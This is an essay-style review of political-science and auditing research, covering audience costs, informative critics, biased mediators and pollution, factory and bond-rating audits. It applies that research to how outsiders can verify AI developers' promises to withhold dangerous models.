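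Support can be just as hard to interpret. The public often rallies round its leaders when a war begins, and if the opposition always joins in, observers can't learn from its support whether the threat is real. Schultz answers that these rallies are usually brief, and smaller when the opposition stays out of them. Levy and Mabe reply that the second point supports their case, because an opposition that can shrink the government's gains has a motive to oppose even a popular war. They offer historical illustrations but do not test their hypotheses against Schultz's, so they show that his assumptions can fail but not how often.

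A rival AI company could have a motive like Tisza's. If a developer withholds a dangerous model, a competitor may call the decision a stunt because it is winning the developer public trust.

Ramsay (2004), in *Politics at the Water's Edge*, points out that an opposition commands no troops and makes no policy, so its statements look like cheap talk, yet Schultz's model treats them as costly signals. In Ramsay's model, these statements can be credible because the opposition wants office but also cares about the national interest, and because voters and the foreign rival hear the same statement. Praise for the government may help the country in the crisis but hurt the opposition at the next election, so the opposition can't say whatever suits it with one audience.

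Ramsay gives the example of Thomas Dewey, the Republican candidate for president in 1948, when the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. President Truman's administration thought Dewey's position mattered so much that it repeatedly sent a senior official to secure his campaign's endorsement. A safety campaigner may face a similar choice, because praising a company's pause might encourage its rivals to pause too but also helps a company the campaigner distrusts.

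### What a biased source can add

The logic applies beyond elections. In 1985, Randall Calvert modelled how a rational decision maker uses imperfect advice, and found that under reasonable conditions it makes sense to favour a biased source, even when a neutral one is at least as easy to consult. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies Calvert's model to foreign policy. When an adviser who usually favours a course of action recommends against it, a leader learns more about the danger than a neutral adviser could have conveyed.

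In the earlier example, 40 of the 100 developers are sincere. If a friendly evaluator endorses all 40 and 80 per cent of the 60 insincere ones, it makes 88 endorsements. Its endorsement therefore raises confidence that a developer is sincere only from 40 to about 45 per cent.

A hostile critic endorses half of the sincere developers and 5 per cent of the insincere ones. Of the 23 developers endorsed, 20 are sincere, so an endorsement raises confidence that a developer is sincere to about 87 per cent. The critic stays silent about the other 77, of whom 20 are sincere, so silence lowers that confidence to about 26 per cent.

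The critic wrongly withholds its endorsement from half of the sincere developers, but its endorsement is still far more useful than the friend's. The critic is ten times as likely to endorse a sincere developer as an insincere one, while the friend is only 1.25 times as likely. A critic who never endorses anybody provides no information, because its silence leaves confidence in a developer's sincerity at 40 per cent.

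The friend refuses to endorse 12 developers, all of them insincere, so a refusal lowers confidence in a developer to zero. Whether an outsider should consult the friend or the critic therefore depends on what the outsider already believes. If he starts at 40 per cent confidence and trusts a developer only above 50 per cent, the critic's endorsement would change his mind, but nothing the friend reports would. If 80 of the 100 developers were sincere, only the friend could change his mind, because the critic's silence would still leave confidence at about 68 per cent, while the friend's refusal would reduce it to zero.

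In *Audi Alteram Partem*, Montanari and Nunnari (2024) ran an experiment on a related choice. Participants could consult one of two sources with opposite biases, each of which told the truth when informed and otherwise gave the answer that matched its bias. In theory, a person does better with the source that leans towards what they already believe, unless the other is sufficiently more reliable. Participants tended to choose the agreeing source when the two were equally reliable. This choice can be sensible even if it looks closed-minded, because an answer that goes against that source's bias is especially persuasive.

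A well-informed critic is worth consulting despite some bias, but not if the critic is too hostile. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an aligned but less informed adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first drop the aligned adviser to keep the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader replaces the informed adviser.

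All these calculations assume that listeners know how readily each source endorses. In practice, listeners have to estimate this from the source's record, and a critic who has never endorsed anyone gives them little evidence.

### When a speaker deserves belief

In their 1998 book *The Democratic Dilemma*, Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins examined when to believe a stranger. *Models from* (Lupia 2004), a set of slides on the book, describes a listener who has to choose between two options and a speaker who tells her which is better. The speaker may lie and may know nothing. When the listener has nothing else to go on, he can persuade her only if she thinks he probably shares her interests and may know something she doesn't.

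A critic who is hostile to a developer is still useful to the public, because the critic wants to expose false promises and the public doesn't want to be fooled by them.

Three outside forces can make up for doubts about a speaker's motives: a penalty for lying, a visible and substantial effort required to speak, and the chance that somebody will check what he says. In the model, checking means that with probability v the listener receives the truth instead of the speaker's message. Suppose the speaker knows the facts, opposes the listener's interests and always lies, and the listener considers the two options equally likely to be better. If v is 0.7, the message she receives is correct 70 per cent of the time, so she should follow it even though she knows the speaker opposes her interests. A third-party verifier could help in this way by checking what staff and critics claim, as well as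 making its own reports.

Lupia and McCubbins tested the theory in the laboratory. Participants earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly, with advice from someone whose interests and knowledge depended on hidden rolls of a die. In some rounds the experimenters added penalties, costs or verification. They also surveyed 1,464 people by telephone and told most of them that a talk show host, either Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending money on prisons. Lupia concludes that a host's influence basically depended on how much listeners thought he knew and how often they agreed with him, and that shared ideology mattered only through these two factors.

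But listeners can be persuaded without learning anything. Lupia notes that unless they already know a good deal, they choose well only if their perceptions of the speaker are correct. If they wrongly think an evaluator is independent, it can persuade them of something false.

### Why a neutral go-between may not be believed

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that a biased mediator can be more credible than a neutral one. When a mediator warns one side that its opponent will fight unless it makes a concession, the warning is credible only if the mediator favours the side being warned, because such a mediator would have advised standing firm if the opponent were weak. A mediator who cares only about peace would give the warning whether or not it was true, since a concession makes war less likely. A mediator who favours the opponent would do the same.

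Kydd illustrates the point with two cases. In 1982, after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, tried to convince Argentina's leaders that Britain would fight. Haig was right, but he sympathised with Britain, and they did not believe him. In 1999, as NATO prepared for a possible ground invasion, Russia's envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, went to Belgrade, and Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, accepted NATO's latest terms. Kydd argues that Milosevic could believe the warning because Russia was known to favour Serbia. He acknowledges a rival account in which Russia had already moved away from Milosevic and the threat of invasion mattered little. Two cases are hardly enough to establish his theory.

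A promise to withhold a model is meant to reassure rather than frighten, so a later paper, Kydd's *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), is more relevant. It is about when a mediator can persuade two parties to trust each other. If the parties deal with each other only once and the mediator doesn't value honesty for its own sake, a mediator biased towards one side fails, and so does one who wants only cooperation. A successful mediator has to care about the issue, hold moderate views on it and not stand to lose too much from conflict.

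Some safety organisations may have trouble being believed when they report that a developer has paused. Suppose an evaluator wants a mutual slowdown above all and tells one developer that a competitor has paused. The evaluator has a motive to report this even if it has doubts, because the report could lead the developer to pause too. The developer may therefore discount the report, however good the evaluator's access to the competitor.

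In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues describe sources of credibility other than bias, including what a mediator stands to lose if caught lying. They argue that democratic mediators risk more by lying because journalists in their countries are more likely to uncover a deception. An evaluator that would lose its funding and its other clients after one false report could similarly be believable without taking sides.

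### Constraints as a bargaining asset

Opponents at home can also help a negotiator. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who visibly cannot concede may get better terms than one who can. If a legislature has forbidden its envoy to accept less than a certain sum, and the other side knows this, pressing the envoy to go lower is useless.

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game in which negotiators bargain with each other at one level and with their own constituents at the other. A side's win-set is the range of agreements its constituents would ratify, and a deal is possible only where the two win-sets overlap. A smaller win-set can get a side better terms, but it makes failure more likely.

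Imagine two developers negotiating over how long both will hold back models above some level of capability. The more cautious company would accept any pause of at least four months, and its rival any pause of up to eight. If they split the difference, they agree on six. Now suppose the cautious company has a published rule against accepting less than seven months, which it can change only with an outside trustee's consent. The range shrinks to seven to eight months, and splitting the difference gives seven and a half. If the rule required nine months, there would be no deal, even though the managers of both companies would have preferred one.

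A company could use the same tactic with a government, and not always to argue for caution. It might say that its investors would block any pause that did not also bind competitors. The claim could be true, but it would also be a convenient excuse for doing less.

Because limits are useful in bargaining, negotiators have reason to invent them. A rival will therefore want evidence that the rule exists, that the trustee is independent and that the managers cannot quietly amend the policy. A verifier could check the documents, and critics inside the company could provide further evidence. If a sales director complains that the trustee refused her a waiver, she confirms the limit against her own interest, provided the company did not stage the complaint.

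Visible divisions can also weaken a company's position. Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, in which a party chooses to break a deal, from involuntary defection, in which its constituents prevent it from keeping one. A developer whose staff and investors are pressing for release may agree to a pause in good faith and then fail to keep it. Its rival therefore has reason to ask who inside the company could overturn the agreement.

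### From threats to promises of restraint

Schultz's theory does not transfer directly to AI developers because he studied governments that might exaggerate their willingness to act. A developer that promises to withhold a model may instead exaggerate its willingness to refrain, and two groups with opposite aims can object.

Some staff and investors may want the company to release the model. When they complain that a finished product is earning nothing, they provide evidence that the company is holding it back. Their complaints also show that managers are under pressure to release the model, so they can make outsiders more confident that the company is withholding it now but less confident that it will still be doing so next year.

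Other critics may call the restraint insufficient, and outsiders need to separate two kinds of complaint. A researcher who thinks the conditions for release are too weak is objecting to the promise itself, and a developer will attract that objection even if it keeps a modest promise perfectly. Only an allegation of a breach, such as a researcher's report that a team is using the model against the rules, is direct evidence that the developer has broken its promise.

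Outsiders also need different critics for the four claims contained in a withholding promise.

| What outsiders want to know | Whose agreement would persuade them most | What that person's dissent might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model as dangerous as the company claims? | A sceptic about AI risk who has seen the tests | The tests are weak, or the sceptic would doubt any result |
| Is danger the real reason for withholding it? | Someone who suspected a publicity campaign and then read the internal records | The records show another motive, or contain too little to settle it |
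| Is the company actually withholding it? | A safety campaigner who has examined the access logs | A breach, if the campaigner can name a specific use |
| Will the promise last? | An investor who wants the model released and has failed to change the policy | The policy is open to pressure, or the investor hopes to make it so |

### What informative dissent requires

Taken together, these theories require five conditions before outsiders can learn much from a critic.

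- The critic needs inside knowledge. Schultz's opposition gets it from the legislature and from past periods in office. Critics who have seen only the company's press release can assess its argument but cannot confirm its facts.
- The critic's interests must conflict with the developer's on the point in question, and listeners must know that they do. If a developer secretly funds a supposed critic who then endorses half of the sincere companies and half of the insincere ones, the endorsement is worthless. Listeners who still take the critic for an opponent will give it 87 per cent confidence when 40 is correct.
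- The critic needs a public voice. Schultz observes that non-democratic governments may argue at length in private, but foreign states hear only one voice. An objection in an internal meeting may change the managers' decision without informing anyone outside.
- The critic needs protection from reprisal, because both support and silence lose their meaning if dissent is dangerous. Suppose that employees fear dismissal unless they sign a letter backing the company's promise, and that the staff sign at 90 per cent of sincere companies and 80 per cent of insincere ones. A signed letter then raises confidence from 40 per cent to only about 43.
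- The critic must gain from being right and lose from being wrong. Schultz's opposition wins votes if it correctly predicts a failure and looks foolish if it attacks a success. Without some such reward, people who know of a breach may not bother to speak, and without a penalty for false alarms, they may condemn every developer alike.

Some of these have partial substitutes. In Lupia and McCubbins' model, a penalty for lying can make up for doubtful motives, and a verifier can give a critic some inside knowledge by sharing its findings. But a critic who relies on the verifier for every fact is not a second source of information, so their agreement should be little more persuasive than the verifier's report alone.

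## Whether leaders pay for broken commitments

A verifier or a well-informed critic can expose a broken promise, but exposure deters developers only if someone then punishes them. Political scientists have studied whether national leaders are punished for breaking promises. Some asked members of the public to judge an imaginary president and usually found that he lost support when he went back on his word. Others examined the records of real crises and found hardly any leaders who were punished for doing so.

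### The price of an empty threat

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, provided the first direct evidence that leaders lose public approval when they break commitments. He told survey respondents about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the US president stayed out of the conflict, and others read that he threatened to send troops and then sent none. Neither president fought, so the gap between their ratings should reflect the effect of the empty threat. The president who made the threat rated 16 percentage points worse. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, 72 per cent cited the president's inconsistency. Respondents penalised empty threats across a wide range of hypothetical crises.

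The two presidents also differ in that only one of them made a threat, and some people dislike threats whether or not the president carries them out. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger, 2016) therefore distinguishes a penalty for inconsistency from a "belligerence cost" for threatening force at all. Separating the two also requires ratings of a president who makes a threat and follows through. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) makes a related criticism of earlier surveys and adds incompetence as a third possible cause. Some of Tomz's 16 points may therefore be a penalty for something other than breaking one's word.

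A developer's audience may be divided in the same way. An investor who thought a pause was foolish will probably welcome the company's decision to abandon it, while a safety campaigner will be angry. The size of the penalty depends on whose support the company needs more.

Party loyalty seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Is There a Trump Effect?*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019) found that respondents on both sides of American politics punished a president for backing down, whether the story named Donald Trump, Barack Obama or no one.

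Even a reliable penalty may be too small to change what a leader does. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out that Tomz had not compared the penalty for backing down with the penalty for going to war. They ran two large survey experiments that measured presidential approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war. A president who expects to lose 16 points of approval by retreating and 20 by fighting an unpopular war will still retreat.

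### Breaking a promise to stay out

Tomz studied a president who promises to act and then does nothing. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) tested the reverse, a president who promises not to act and then does. This experiment is the closest of these studies to the case of a developer that releases a model it had promised to withhold.

The researchers recruited 2,226 people between June and August 2014 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone read about the same invasion, but they varied what the president first said, whether he then sent troops, and whether he cited new information for changing course. About 370 people read each version.

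| What the president said | What he did | Reason for the change | Respondents who approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| He would stay out | Stayed out | – | 51% |
| He would stay out | Sent troops | None given | 41% |
| He would stay out | Sent troops | New information | 51% |
| He would send troops | Sent troops | – | 53% |
| He would send troops | Stayed out | None given | 29% |
| He would send troops | Stayed out | New information | 65% |

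Levy and colleagues compared presidents whose crises ended the same way. Among those who stayed out, an empty threat lowered approval by 22 points. Among those who sent troops, a broken promise to stay out lowered it by less, 12 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 19). In both cases, worry about whether other countries would believe future American promises explained much of the disapproval.

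Dislike of threats could explain the difference by itself. If respondents deduct a fixed number of points for making a threat and another for breaking one's word, a president who makes an empty threat loses both, so the two deductions add up to 22. When troops go in, the promise-breaker loses points only for breaking his word and the president in the comparison only for his threat, so the deductions differ by 12. The deductions would then be 17 points for the broken word and 5 for the threat. The assumption is crude, and four percentages are too few to test it. But if it is roughly right, people minded a broken promise of restraint about as much as a broken threat.

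Two other rows are more relevant to a developer deciding whether to keep its promise. The president who promised to stay out and did so had 51 per cent approval, while the one who broke the same promise had 41 per cent. The 10-point difference includes whatever people thought of the intervention itself.

The finding may not be robust. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), an unreviewed preprint, reports repeating the experiment in July and August 2021. Respondents again penalized a president for empty threats, but they were no less supportive of one who intervened after promising to stay out than of one who behaved consistently. The preprint suggests that the penalty for breaking a promise to stay out may depend on the period or the context. With one result on each side, it would be unwise to assume that the public reliably punishes a leader for abandoning restraint.

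The sample was also younger and better educated than the American adult population. Of the 2014 respondents, 86 per cent were under 44, compared with 44 per cent of American adults, and 47 per cent had a degree, compared with 30 per cent. The results were similar within subgroups, though sometimes less statistically certain.

### What a good reason does to the penalty

In the 2014 experiment, giving a reason removed almost all of the penalty for breaking a commitment. When the president cited new information for breaking his promise to stay out, his approval rose from 41 to 51 per cent, the same as for a president who had kept the promise. The effect was even larger for empty threats, where a president who backed down because of new information rated 14 points higher than one who had stayed out from the start.

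The political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found something similar in 2012. Levy and colleagues report that 33 per cent of respondents in that study approved of a president who never got involved, and 39 per cent approved of one who made a threat and then withdrew it after receiving new information. The 6-point difference was not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that a good reason can cancel the penalty than that it raises approval.

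The "new information" in these stories combined intelligence that the president's original course was against American interests with military experts' agreement that he should change it. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the two separately and found that each reduced the penalty, the intelligence slightly more. A developer could offer both kinds of reason by announcing that its latest tests show the safeguards working and that outside specialists agree.

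Some people excuse a leader's broken commitment by assuming he had new information. Among respondents who had read nothing about new information, those whose president broke a promise to stay out were 8 points more likely to think he had received some than those whose president dropped a threat. The public may similarly assume that a company releasing a once-dangerous model has made it safer.

Accepting such reasons is often right. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, mention that the Reagan administration withdrew a threat to Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there. Carrying out the threat anyway would have been foolish. A promise to withhold a model should also lapse if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

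A leader who makes an excuse usually controls the evidence for it. Snyder and Borghard describe an early draft in which Levendusky and Horowitz concluded that the president's control over what the public hears early in a crisis mattered most to whether people punished him. A developer has at least as much control over its test results. The experiments also presented the new information as undisputed fact, so they do not show how people respond when an informed critic calls the excuse false.

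A verifier has to catch more breaches when the developer has a plausible excuse. In the earlier example of a developer that gains 400 by cheating, an excuse that cuts the loss from exposure from 1,000 to 500 raises the share of breaches the verifier has to catch from 40 to 80 per cent. Challenging the excuse may be easier than improving detection that much. A verifier that has seen the test results can report whether they support the developer's reason, and whether the developer had them before it decided or looked for them afterwards.

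A company can also use the same verifier to deflect blame for an unpopular decision. Todd Allee and Paul Huth found in 2006 that leaders facing an unpopular territorial or legal concession try to avoid a domestic backlash by obtaining a ruling from an international court or arbitrator, which they can then blame. A developer that wants to release a withheld model has a similar incentive to seek an outside opinion, and it may ask a narrow question that is likely to get the answer it wants.

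### Why the crisis records disagree

If voters punish empty threats, as the surveys suggest, foreign governments should take threats from democracies more seriously. Schultz's 1999 data on disputes supported this, but Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser challenged such evidence in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012). According to Snyder and Borghard's summary of an earlier version of the critique, a large proportion of the disputes in the standard databases contained no threat of the relevant kind. Downes and Sechser assembled a new set of explicit military threats and found no relationship between a country's type of government and whether its threats succeeded.

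Including irrelevant cases can create a false result. Suppose targets resist 60 per cent of real threats and 20 per cent of minor incidents, such as a patrol boat straying across a border, whichever country is responsible. If 20 of a democracy's 100 recorded disputes are real threats and the rest are minor incidents, it meets resistance in 28. If 50 of a dictatorship's 100 are real threats, it meets resistance in 40. The democracy looks more credible, although targets resist both countries' real threats at the same rate.

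Even a sound correlation would leave the cause uncertain. Snyder and Borghard note that Schultz's later work showed that democratic leaders generally avoided irrevocable threats unless the opposition agreed with the policy. Targets may therefore give way because the threatening country is united, rather than because its leader would be punished for retreating. That would support Schultz's argument about informative oppositions but provide little evidence for audience costs.

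Selection is another problem, as it is in the study of dissent, because leaders who fear a heavy penalty avoid making threats they might not carry out. Defenders of the theory say this is why researchers see so few leaders punished. Snyder and Borghard reply that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that historians can observe what happens to those leaders.

They searched crises since 1945 for these consequences, concentrating on democracies that had threatened dictatorships. They chose cases that should have suited the theory, such as clear ultimatums backed by a show of force. They found no clear example of what would have been the most convincing evidence, a public that opposed military action but still punished its leader for threatening it and not following through.

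Britain backed down in the Suez crisis of 1956, which involved the clearest ultimatum, and Snyder and Borghard conclude that the domestic audience did not punish the leader for the empty threat. In the Iran hostage crisis the audience did punish the American president, but the public already wanted tough action and may have been punishing his policy rather than his inconsistency. Snyder and Borghard raise the same doubt about a favourite example, the 1898 confrontation between Britain and France at Fashoda on the Nile. The British public was already furious, and the cabinet was pressing the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, to stand firm, before he published his uncompromising letters to the French, which appeared to commit him to his position.

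In 2012, Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen crises between great powers and found no evidence that audience costs played a part in any of them. Historians can miss a fear that leaders never wrote down, so these searches do not prove that the penalty is zero, but they make it hard to believe that it usually decides how a crisis ends.

The surveys and the histories can both be right because they measure different things. A survey isolates the effect of a broken commitment by telling every respondent about it in a few sentences. Snyder and Borghard argue that this makes the failure more noticeable than ordinary news coverage would. The record of a real crisis includes everything else that competes for the public's attention, so historians cannot isolate the effect of the broken commitment. Together, the two kinds of evidence suggest that people dislike inconsistency when they notice it and when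 they have no stronger opinion about the policy.

Neither method is much help in studying a promise of restraint made long before the temptation to break it. Snyder and Borghard limited their search to threats made during crises and excluded earlier public commitments, which are the kind developers make in their safety frameworks.

### How vague words avoid the penalty

Leaders also avoid punishment by choosing words that they can later reinterpret. In the 1970s, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing studied twentieth-century crises and, as Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard recount, found no threat that created a commitment the leader did not already have. Warnings of unspecified "grave consequences" were much more common than threats of a definite military response. When leaders did issue unambiguous ultimatums, they had almost always already decided to fight.

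A leader who has made an ambiguous threat can back down by saying that the opponent's action was not the kind he had warned about, that a minor measure fulfilled the threat, or that the real response will come later. He can also extend a deadline. *Trade Rage* describes how President Trump threatened to increase tariffs, then on 1 December postponed the increase until at least early March, and by 25 February had extended the deadline indefinitely. He never had to announce that he had dropped the threat.

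Leaders can reinterpret promises of restraint just as easily. In 1861 Abraham Lincoln declared that he would not invade the Southern states. After the attack on Fort Sumter, he wrote that he did not intend to invade Virginia "as I understand the word invasion". According to Levy and colleagues, by the end of June he had called two war councils to authorise an offensive there.

A developer can similarly interpret "release" narrowly, maintaining that sales to partners or a slightly altered version do not count. Levy and colleagues suspect that many of their respondents heard the president's promise to stay out as a promise to stay out "at this time", which would make a later intervention seem less inconsistent. Readers of a company's announcement may also assume that its commitment applies only for now, or the company may claim afterwards that they should have.

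Neither the public nor a verifier can tell whether a developer has broken a vague commitment. OpenAI, for example, promises to wait until it has "sufficiently minimized" a risk. An inspector with complete access could describe the safeguards but would have no agreed standard for deciding whether the promise was broken. To provide one, the developer would have to define in advance what counts as release, including internal and partner use, and which test results would end the restriction.

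Leaders have respectable reasons for staying vague. Snyder and Borghard point out that a government learns about its opponent during a crisis, so locking itself in too early would cause unnecessary wars. A developer also learns about its model after making a promise. It can keep some flexibility without being vague if it publishes the conditions under which it would change its mind and lets an outsider confirm that they have been met. An excuse that meets those conditions deserves more trust than one the company came up with in the week of the launch.

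### From presidents to companies

Researchers have applied the idea of audience costs beyond military crises, to environmental agreements and other international commitments. Bearce and Cook (2015) call the experimental results so far "somewhat mixed". None of the experiments described here measured how the public responds when a company breaks a pledge, so any estimate for AI developers is a guess based on a very different kind of case.

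There are reasons to expect the public to punish a developer only lightly for breaking a commitment. A survey respondent can express disapproval of a president in a few seconds, but a customer who wants to punish a developer has to give up a product or pay to switch to another. If the developer broke a promise to withhold a model, that customer may gain access to something better, and investors may benefit too. Staff, regulators and business partners might punish the developer more than the general public would, but the surveys did not measure how these groups would respond.

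Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that audience costs require a free press, because without one the public cannot reliably learn whether a leader's foreign policy has succeeded or failed. Reporters can see for themselves whether troops have landed, but they would usually need a verifier to tell them that a company had broken a promise to withhold a model.

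## How auditors behave in other industries

A verifier that finds a broken promise may have its own reasons not to report it. Private auditors inspect factories, company accounts and bonds, and in most of these markets the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Several studies have measured how that arrangement affects auditors' reports. The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment in western India that changed the incentives of pollution auditors.

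### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the system normally worked. An auditor visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Although an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

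Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and moved 233 to a new one with four changes:

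- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, typically within about ten days.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

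Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with an independent measurement in both groups.

| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors placed just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
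| Particulate readings that the repeat checks placed there | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but the repeat checks found that 59 per cent did. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent across all pollutants, although auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

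These figures also give a rough idea of how often a pass was correct. Under the old system, the repeat checks found 56 of every 100 readings within the limit, while auditors reported about 85. If auditors never failed a reading that was really within the limit, about two in three passes were correct. The same calculation for the new system gives about nine in ten.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system, so better auditors did not cause the improvement.

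The plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28 per cent reduction. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants.

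The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of those where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Better audits made every plant more likely to be exposed, but only the worst polluters had much to lose from it.

### What the experiment cannot separate

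The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat checks and accuracy bonuses together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, which is plausible but not an empirical result. If auditors receive higher fees but nobody checks their work, they can keep the money or pass some of it back to the plant. If someone checks their work but plants still choose them, a reputation for leniency brings in business. Random assignment also fails if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

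The evidence about individual parts of the new system is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, but something else might have changed at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system when the colleges had recently checked one of their clients in that group, which suggests that the risk of a repeat check matters by itself.

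Two years may also be too short to see how people adapt. The colleges doing the repeat checks could eventually collude with the auditors. Still, the results persuaded the regulator. According to 3ie (2019), which funded the study, the regulator's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. Duflo and colleagues put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but warn that these numbers are far from definitive.

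### Who finds violations in factories

Large clothing, toy and electronics brands hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected labour standard. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) recount that case in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. They also analyse 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compare different audits of the same factory, which removes the effect of lasting differences between factories. The average audit found 6.5 violations.

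Auditors reported 8 per cent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer did. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4 per cent fewer than teams that did not. This second comparison allows for the general decline in violations from one audit to the next, so factories fixing their problems does not by itself explain the gap. Teams with more training in auditing skills found more violations, as did teams with at least one woman, but a graduate degree made no clear difference. Auditors found slightly more violations on unannounced visits than on announced ones, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

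The effect of payment is much smaller than the change in Gujarat. One possible reason is that the brands nearly always decided which suppliers to audit and who would pay, so suppliers had little chance to shop for a lenient auditor. But the two studies measure different things. Nobody repeated these factory inspections, so Short and colleagues know only how many violations the auditors reported, not how many existed. They also did not assign the auditors or the method of payment at random, although the auditing company told them it chose teams mainly for language skills and availability.

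### Bond ratings and company accounts

A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. The two main American agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, switched from charging investors to charging borrowers at different times in the 1970s. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged borrowers. After Standard & Poor's began charging borrowers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in larger fees.

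Ratings rose only for the bonds where leniency was most profitable. That fits poorly with the possibility that the higher ratings were accurate because borrowers who pay also supply better information. A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which Duflo and colleagues cite, found a similar pattern when it compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by borrowers had more business at stake.

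The best-known failure of a paid auditor is Arthur Andersen's at the energy company Enron. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and argue that it overlooked signs of fraud to keep a valuable client. Andersen's decades-old reputation did not protect investors. The case does not show how often such conflicts corrupt audits, because people remember Enron for its collapse, not as a typical client.

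### A code of conduct with no outside checks

Paying an auditor may still be better than having none. In 1989, after the Bhopal disaster in India and a steep fall in public trust, the American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that in the programme's first years, companies set their own targets, assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report that the chief executive had signed but no outsider had to verify. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel members but had never done so for poor performance.

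King and Lenox tested the programme with government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared facilities of similar size in the same line of business. Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and King and Lenox found no evidence that joining made them improve faster.

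Companies chose whether to join the association, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. The study also cannot separate the effect of having no inspections from the effect of having no punishment. But the results are still a reason for caution about safety frameworks, because a published code can make careful and careless companies look alike.

### Inspectors who work on site

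AI developers and evaluators cite bank examiners and resident nuclear inspectors as models for embedded evaluators. Both usually work for public authorities with legal powers, so the company they inspect cannot hire or dismiss them, but they may still become too lenient.

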